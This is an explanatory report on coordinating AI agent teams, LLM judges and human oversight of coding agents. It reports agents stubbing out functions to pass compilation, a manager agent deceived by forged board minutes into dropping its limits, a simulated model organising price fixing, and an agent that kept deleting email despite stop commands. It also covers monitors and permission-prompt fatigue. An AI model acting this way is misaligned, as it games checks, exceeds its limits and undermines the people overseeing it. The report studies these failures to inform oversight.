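Layers of planners created a new problem that Cursor calls "split-brain design". Two planners that had no information about each other would build the same feature in different ways. In other cases, planners had this information but kept reversing each other's changes.

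Cursor's next version made some decisions central again. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), planners now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and they must ensure that no two branches decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents. A separate agent reconciles decisions that contradict each other, and a neutral agent settles conflicts between edits to the same file. These agents have the final say on one dispute at a time, so they don't need to read everyone's work.

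Cursor tested the changes by having the old and new versions build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet or the original code, although that code was probably in the underlying models' training data. Cursor then checked the results against millions of database queries with known answers.

After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the old version passed 11% to 77%. Every run of the new version eventually reached 100%. The new version's agents also coordinated better. With the model Grok 4.5, they produced fewer than 1,000 editing conflicts in four hours, while the old version produced more than 70,000 before Cursor paused it in its second hour.

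The test shows that a hierarchy can fail badly if its planners' responsibilities overlap. Both versions used planners and workers, so the test didn't compare a hierarchy with a single agent or a team of equals.

Lin also found that only the planners needed an expensive model. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. This seems to conflict with the suggestion from Google's experiment that strong models are more useful as workers, but Cursor's cheaper workers could program well and received detailed instructions. When Claude Fable 5 replaced Opus as planner, it used fewer tokens, but its workers used several times as many, which made the whole run more expensive.

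### A coordinator trained for the job

Anthropic and Cursor improved their coordinators mainly by rewriting instructions and redesigning the system around the coordinators. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot reports training its coordinator, which can start up to 100 workers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that openly discloses training a coordinator this way, though Moonshot hasn't released enough detail for others to reproduce it.

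Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. It trained only the coordinator and kept the workers fixed, because a wrong final answer isn't enough to tell whether the coordinator or a worker was at fault. Training both together could have rewarded or penalised the wrong one.

The main difficulty was what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", in which the coordinator falls back on working alone, one step at a time, even though it could start workers. Moonshot describes this as common but doesn't say how often it happened. Cursor's overloaded executor similarly did the work itself.

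To prevent serial collapse, Moonshot used a reward with three parts:

reward = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards the coordinator for starting workers. On its own, this would encourage it to start many workers with pointless tasks, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The second part therefore rewards it for subtasks that workers complete. The third rewards a good final result. During training, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero, so that by the end only the final result is rewarded. Rewarding the use of workers indefinitely would be a mistake because a single agent sometimes works better, as in Google's Minecraft tasks.

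Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which in each stage is the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the coordinator spends one step starting three workers that need 4, 5 and 30 steps, the stage takes 31 critical steps. Adding more workers with short tasks wouldn't shorten the stage, but splitting the 30-step task equally among three workers would reduce it to 11.

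### How well the trained coordinator works

On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with its team of workers. A single agent achieved most of this gain by discarding its history each time its context filled up. It scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the team.

Moonshot also reports that the team was 3 to 4.5 times faster on WideSearch, which tests the ability to collect many facts from the web. The technical report gives this range for execution time, while the announcement on the Kimi website gives it for critical steps, which can differ in length.

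An independent test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It had ten models coordinate workers on 400 tasks, including file downloads, web research and long reports. Kimi K2.5 came ninth with an average score of 32.8, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. Kimi did better on tasks that depended on choosing and instructing the right workers, where it came second in two out of three.

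Kimi also ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Starting many workers was apparently easier to learn than dividing the work well. However, the test didn't use Moonshot's own system. Coordinators had to choose workers from a fixed set of other models and couldn't use tools or answer the question themselves, so Kimi was tested under conditions it wasn't trained for.

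As a group, the ten models were worse at combining the workers' results than at dividing the task or assigning its parts. A language model graded these skills, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. Delegation still helped overall. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model Gao and colleagues tested in both roles, averaged 23.8 working alone and 33.1 as a coordinator, though some of that gain may have come from workers that were better than Haiku at particular tasks.

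## Anthropic's shop and its lenient manager agent

The coordinators at Anthropic, Cursor and Moonshot mostly divide work among many agents, but a central agent can also check a worker's decisions. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried this in Project Vend, where one agent ran a small office shop and another became its chief executive. The chief executive could refuse lenient deals for customers but approved most of them.

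### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, had no manager. It lost money, gave discounts indiscriminately and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius also got better tools. Its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, a browser let it compare suppliers' prices, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a product request.

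The manager was an agent named Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported to it on Slack. In one message, Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval and ruled out any margin below 50%. Cash therefore had the final say on exceptions, although Claudius still had to check with a person before buying stock.

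### What the manager changed

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

Refunds can cost more than the discounts they replace. Suppose a shop sells items for $20 and gives 50 discounts of 20% and five full refunds each month. The discounts cost $200 and the refunds $100. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the discounts cost $40 and the refunds $300, so the total rises from $300 to $340. Anthropic doesn't give the real amounts, so it's unclear whether Cash saved the shop any money.

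The approval rate doesn't directly measure bad judgement, because some requests should be approved, such as a refund for an order that never arrived. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the approved requests were reasonable.

The business improved, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic suggests this may have happened despite the manager, and gives more credit to the fixed procedures. Because Claudius checked costs and delivery times before giving a quote, its prices were higher and its waits longer, but both were more realistic. This would help because an agent that has looked up the $60 cost of a cube is less likely to sell it for $40 by mistake.

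The evidence can't separate these effects precisely, because Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions while the shop was open. Even the fall in discounts may not be due to the manager, since Anthropic also gave Claudius better instructions on discounting and staff had begun to tire of haggling. A proper test would run similar shops with and without the manager, and with and without the procedures.

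The manager agent's eight approvals for every refusal come from one shop and one group of customers, some of whom were trying to trick the agent, so the ratio can't be used to predict how often other manager agents would give in.

### Two agents with the same blind spots

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic observed that they shared many deficiencies. When an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January, neither agent objected. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 per pound. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. The second agent added no protection because it missed the same problem as the first.

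The leniency probably has a different cause, the agents' training to be helpful. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of their problems by leading them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Instructions to be tough didn't reliably override this. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon's founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall telling Cash to put profit first and say it was strict at first. But Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception, and eventually the two would hold the same view.

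Petersson guesses that hours of messages between the agents displaced outside information from their context, so both reverted to behaving like helpful assistants. That might also explain why they sometimes spent the night messaging each other about "eternal transcendence".

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found another way to get past the manager. Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, describes a version of the shop in the Journal's newsroom. Without a manager, Claudius ended up more than $1,000 in the red. After Anthropic added Cash and a newer model, Claudius refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and fake board minutes, according to which the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the message to Cash, who discussed it with Claudius and accepted it, and everything was free again. Anthropic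 and Andon suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals more easily because its context had filled up, so the shared model may not be the only cause.

The pair worked better on a later Sonnet model. According to Backlund, Cash now runs new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests. Claudius is also better at avoiding prices that are too low, so it needs less supervision. A clear division of work had already helped with Clothius, a third agent that designed and sold branded clothing. Anthropic considered it a more successful addition than Cash. Overlapping jobs still caused trouble. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until after it had placed the order.

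Andon still uses a central agent. Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon's newer shops and cafés has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with other agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. But how such a manager behaves may depend on the model. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised price fixing with its competitors. If both the worker and the manager ran on that model, the manager might too readily approve ruthless deals instead of generous ones.

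### Judges that prefer their own model's answers

Experiments that use language models as judges measure the models' shared tendencies more reliably than observing one shop can. Most of these experiments test which answer a judge prefers, which differs somewhat from deciding whether a customer should get a refund.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. For each answer, the measure of bias was

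bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that runs on the author's model

A positive number means that the judge placed its own model's answer closer to first than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges showed the bias. If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average, the model that wrote it would typically rank it between second and third. Because all the judges ranked the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

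This can happen even when a judge doesn't recognise its own writing, because it may accept the mistakes it would make itself.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar pattern of models favoring answers from their own model family. Judges from four families of openly available models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) made 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the possible support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The average difference across the four families was 6.7 points.

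This calculation compares how different judges treated the same answers. The Qwen judge treated Qwen's answers 16 points more favorably than everyone else's, but about half of that gap reflects the strength of Qwen's answers rather than bias.

Familiarity may explain much of the preference. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference.

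Not every model favours its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controlled for differences in quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. A designer therefore has to test the particular model for this bias.

The closest parallel to Cash's job is in *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in which judges decide whether a response is acceptable. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and how often each model gave poor responses.

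### First answers, long answers and claims of authority

The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Reversing the order of a pair changed which answer the same judge picked in 55.4% of cases.

The Gemma judge reversed itself 78.8% of the time, which is too often to be explained by random wavering alone. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability *p* each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. The 78.8% rate is about what one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of its content. These are older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

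Judges also reward length. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Evidence on authority is less precise. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes judges preferring answers with details such as citations of authoritative sources, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Neither paper gives a figure for these effects. The forged board minutes in the newsroom show that an appeal to authority can have a large effect, but that case involved only one trick and one pair of agents.

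### Judges inside a multi-agent system

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether several agents judge more fairly than one. In one design, a debate, a judge gave a verdict, a critic challenged it for three rounds, and the judge made the final decision. In another, a "meta-judge" read the verdicts of several models and wrote its own, much as a coordinator does with its workers' results.

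To look for bias, Ma and colleagues changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the order of two answers, made one answer longer without making it much better, or added a statement that most people preferred one of them. These are the shares of verdicts that changed on a set of general questions, averaged over GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3:

| What changed | Single judge | After debate with a copy of itself | Meta-judge with four models' verdicts |
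|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 19% | 30% | 17% |
| Length of one answer | 27% | 35% | 25% |
| Claim about what most people prefer | 24% | 27% | 25% |

Debate made verdicts less stable, mostly in the first round. The meta-judge was about as stable as a single judge, but generally less stable when it had only two verdicts to read.

The measure can't separate bias from inconsistency, because a judge that changes its mind at random also gives different verdicts. The critic had instructions to disagree, which probably added to the inconsistency. Either way, an agent whose verdict changes after an irrelevant edit is a poor choice to make the final decision. Cash and Claudius had a different problem, since they talked until they agreed.

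### Which remedies have measured effects

Using a judge from a different model family than the worker avoids the judge's preference for its own family, which amounted to 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends this as a general rule. But the judge may still make the same mistakes as the worker, as the research on correlated errors found. Switching families also might not have made the shop's manager much stricter, because other companies train their models to be helpful too.

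Using several judges helps only if the panel is balanced. When one judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel belonged to the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families.

The usual remedy for order effects is to show the judge each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if both orders give the same winner, and recording a tie otherwise. This stops a judge from deciding a contest by position alone, but it would have left more than half of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons as ties. It also doesn't remove family preference, since the 6.7-point effect remained after the swap. The method can't be applied to a manager like Cash, which considered one request at a time and so had no pair to swap.

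*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* mentions a statistical correction for the effect of longer answers. This correction is better suited to comparing models over many questions than to a coordinator's decision about one draft.

Giving judges written criteria has not stopped them from favouring their own answers. In the medical experiment, they did so both with and without a list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Pombal, Rei and Martins, in which the preference persisted even when judges answered yes-or-no questions based on supposedly objective criteria. If workers can see the criteria, they may learn to use the right keywords without improving the work.

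The 1.22-place bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden, so hiding them isn't enough to prevent it. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 places.

A critic without the judge's bias can help in a debate. Ma and colleagues used a model modified with PINE, which changes how the model processes text positions so that order no longer affects it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict in 83% of swapped pairs, compared with 79% when it judged alone and 65% when it debated a copy of itself. Adding the modified model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference. The meta-judge didn't favour that model's verdicts, perhaps because it couldn't detect that they were less biased.

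Fixed rules in code are the least tested of these remedies. Anthropic's procedures were instructions that Claudius could still misapply, and Cash could waive its own rule about margins. A program could enforce that rule by refusing any sale below twice the item's cost, whatever reason the customer gave. It would also need limits on refunds and store credits, since the shop gave more of both when discounts fell. It could accept changes to the manager's powers only from an authorised account, which would have stopped the fake board minutes from taking effect. A rule about margins wouldn't have caught the onion contract, though, because nobody had anticipated that kind of problem.

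A limit also has to hold when someone asks for an exception. According to the Hebrew version of Stern's article in Globes, an Israeli newspaper, Claudius at first needed a person's approval for orders, and could later spend up to $80 on a single purchase without it. It still ordered a PlayStation 5, which costs several times as much, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't work.

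## Human review when agents write most of the code

A person who must approve every result limits how much a multi-agent system can deliver. A coordinating agent that must read its workers' reports limits the system in a similar way, but people read far more slowly. Software companies ran into this limit early because many require a second programmer to review each change before it enters the shared code. The programmer who wrote the change submits it as a pull request, and the reviewer comments on it, asks for revisions or approves it for merging.

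Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The article cites Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing a change takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%, the whole process can become only five times faster, even if writing becomes instant.

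### How a review queue grows

Suppose a reviewer clears ten pull requests an hour on average. The requests arrive at random moments, and some take much longer to review than others. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, if *λ* requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear *μ*, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours

With *μ* at ten, the formula gives these results:

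| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |

The reviewer has spare time in every row, but a quiet 15 minutes in the morning doesn't help when six requests arrive together after lunch. If ten or more requests arrive an hour, the queue grows without limit. At twelve an hour, it grows by about 16 requests in an eight-hour day.

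A team that hires more reviewers can review more code, but the number of agents can grow faster than the number of people who know the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the code-hosting site GitHub received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

With the same reviewers, a team can slow the agents down. Cutting arrivals from 9.5 to 8 an hour reduces the average time from two hours to half an hour, but it also reduces output by 16%. In theory, reviewing less of each item works even better. If an average review takes five minutes instead of six, the reviewer can clear twelve an hour, and the average time at 9.5 arrivals falls to 24 minutes with no loss of output. The remaining option is to let something else decide, such as a test or another agent. If 20 requests arrive each hour and an automated check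 settles 12 of them, the reviewer handles only 8.

Shorter reviews are probably the easiest of these to drift into, since nobody has to announce them and the output figures don't suffer.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit.

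It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times. Some stricter methods gave smaller effects, and developers chose when to start using the tools.

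Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the baseline, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. In the queueing example, the average time is 12 minutes at five arrivals an hour, but at ten arrivals an hour the queue never stops growing.

The company avoided that outcome by reviewing less and automating more. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of the change:

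| What a person did | Per 100 pull requests at the start | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but most of the extra pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

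A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, since a simple, correct change may need none. The records don't include how long reviewers spent reading. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which should have given them more to comment on.

### Faster on average, slower under review

He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from first commit to merge. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth took about 66 hours or more. This figure fell in early 2026, which might suggest that reviewers had caught up.

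Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the volume rose, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure improved because more pull requests went through without a person commenting. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than the same author's other pull requests of similar size from the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. take this as a sign of more engagement by reviewers rather than more rework by authors. AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways the comparison couldn't capture.

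### What a steady revert rate leaves out

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the beginning. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the paper calls essentially flat.

The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo more changes if lighter review had let through many that broke the product immediately. He and colleagues also found that, within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But the developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general.

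The number of faults can rise even if the share of changes reverted stays steady. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, and customers are affected by the number of failures. Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look too low. Suppose developers typically revert a bad change a month after merging it, and the volume of changes grows by 10% a month. This month's reverts then come from last month's smaller batch but are divided by this month's larger one, so the rate looks about 9% lower than it is.

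Many defects never lead to a revert. A security hole or hard-to-maintain code may go unnoticed for a long time, and developers can repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the data can't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because it depends on the same review process that had become more lenient.

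Silent approvals may never have caught many faults. If so, skipping them would leave the revert rate unchanged, and the company would have lost little protection. It could test this by giving experienced reviewers a random sample of automatically approved changes and counting the serious faults they find. But reviews also teach programmers about code they didn't write, and the test wouldn't measure the loss of that knowledge, which somebody will need when the automated checks fail.

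The company is only one case, and its generous budgets and many new projects make it a favourable one, so other companies may gain less output. The paper also can't show whether those companies would give up as much human review.

### Letting tests decide

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun to Rust relied much more openly on automated decisions. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Sumner had created it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand. Memory management mistakes had caused crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

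*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner was the supervising engineer for about 50 workflows, which ran up to 64 Claude agents at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation itself took about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the result compile and pass its tests.

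For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled but would have freed memory while another component was still using it. However, all the agents were copies of Claude, so they may have shared some blind spots.

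Bun's tests had the advantage of predating the new code. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner relied on the suite to judge whether the program behaved correctly, decided that passing it was a good enough reason to merge the port, and merged only after the entire suite had passed on all six platforms.

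### What the supervising engineer read

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then read the resulting guide and a list of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. While the agents ran, he read their outputs and checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. He also read "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust side by side, but doesn't say how much of the total that was. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands on his own computer.

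He can't have read every line in 11 days. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them once would take about 200 days at an assumed 500 lines an hour for ten hours a day. In 11 days, he could have read about 5% of them.

When Sumner found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing each instance. The agents had been asked to make the code compile, and had started replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Changing the instructions is a much better use of a supervisor's time than correcting placeholders one by one, provided the supervisor notices the pattern.

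### The defects that got through

By 8 July, less than two months after the merge, the team knew of 19 features that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

For example, Zig runs the code inside an "assert" check in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose disappears from the version that users receive. One such check contained a step that added a file to a list, so that step disappeared too. Automatic page updates then failed in some React projects, although everything worked in the debugging version.

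Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code, marked as a placeholder in a comment. The value reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. Two reviewing agents and the test suite missed the problem, but a person reading that line might well have questioned it.

These 19 faults are only the ones people had found by July. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, though some of those fixes came from further work after the merge. Neither count measures how serious the bugs were. Still, the port was good enough for Anthropic to use in Claude Code from 17 June, well before the new Bun's general release. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code used the port by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

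Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because the old program defined the correct behaviour and a large test suite already existed. A new feature has no old version to match, and if agents write both the feature and its tests, they can build the same misunderstanding into both. For the heat-pump report, tests could confirm that the calculations run, but not that the conclusion follows from the field studies.

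People can also use tests to choose what to read. After the merge, Bun's team set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. In 100 billion runs, it led to about 15 pull requests, which agents wrote and people reviewed.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The number depends less on how many agents are running than on how often each one needs a decision. For a steady workload, it is

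agents per supervisor = decisions the supervisor can make per hour × hours between one agent's decisions

The reviewer in the queueing example can comfortably make eight decisions an hour. If each agent needs a decision every two hours, the reviewer can supervise 16 agents. If each needs one every eight hours, the reviewer can supervise 64, the size of Sumner's team at its peak. But in their busiest hour, Sumner's agents made 695 commits. Approving each commit at eight an hour would have taken 87 reviewers.

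Anthropic works on a much larger scale. In September 2026, it announced that about 30,000 agents at a time had been doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform in August. Even if each agent needed only one decision every eight hours, Anthropic would need about 470 such reviewers on duty day and night.

Automated monitors do most of the checking. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system checks the agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to a person for review each week.

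These monitors look for threats and worrying patterns of behaviour, so the 50 cases aren't a count of the code changes people reviewed. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured. In the 26% of AI research and development that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Neither report gives the number of supervisors or how much of the work they read.

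People could examine fifty cases a week properly, since at an hour each they would take little more than one person's working week. But automated systems select the one case in 2,000 that reaches a person by ranking it above the rest, so the quality of human supervision depends on that ranking. To estimate how many serious cases the ranking misses, Anthropic would also need people to review a random sample of the records that the monitors ranked low or never flagged.

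## Permission prompts and the quality of human approval

Sending just a few cases to a person makes a system safer only if that person decides well. Much of the evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

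### Why a careful reviewer may approve 99% of requests

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who approves 93% of requests at random, without reading them, has a lower approval rate but lets through about nine of the ten harmful requests and refuses about 69 harmless ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, you need to know how often each approves harmful requests.

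Anthropic supports its reading of the 97% by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows they are willing to object. However, a plan gives users more to object to than a single command does. Users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, but they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These choices also distort the approval rate, which counts only the prompts that appeared.

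Even an attentive user may not have the information needed to judge a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, adds that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

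### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But interruptions were also more common among experienced users. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

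Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Users who approve each action beforehand rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop watching.

Users interrupt for different reasons, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were reactions to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. More interruptions may therefore reflect more impatience as well as more vigilance. The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start, since the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

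Supervising an agent by interrupting it also depends on the agent stopping when told to. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent access to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. Anthropic estimates, however, that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from other companies' systems were irreversible.

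### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To find out how often people notice a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

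Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The low refusal rate is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because everybody should have refused this command.

The testers had less at stake than a developer working on a real project, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with auto mode, an automatic filter that approves or blocks actions for the user. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

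The filter blocked nearly nine in ten of the same dangerous commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the filter would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped six more commands than the filter did alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

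### Doctors who received wrong advice

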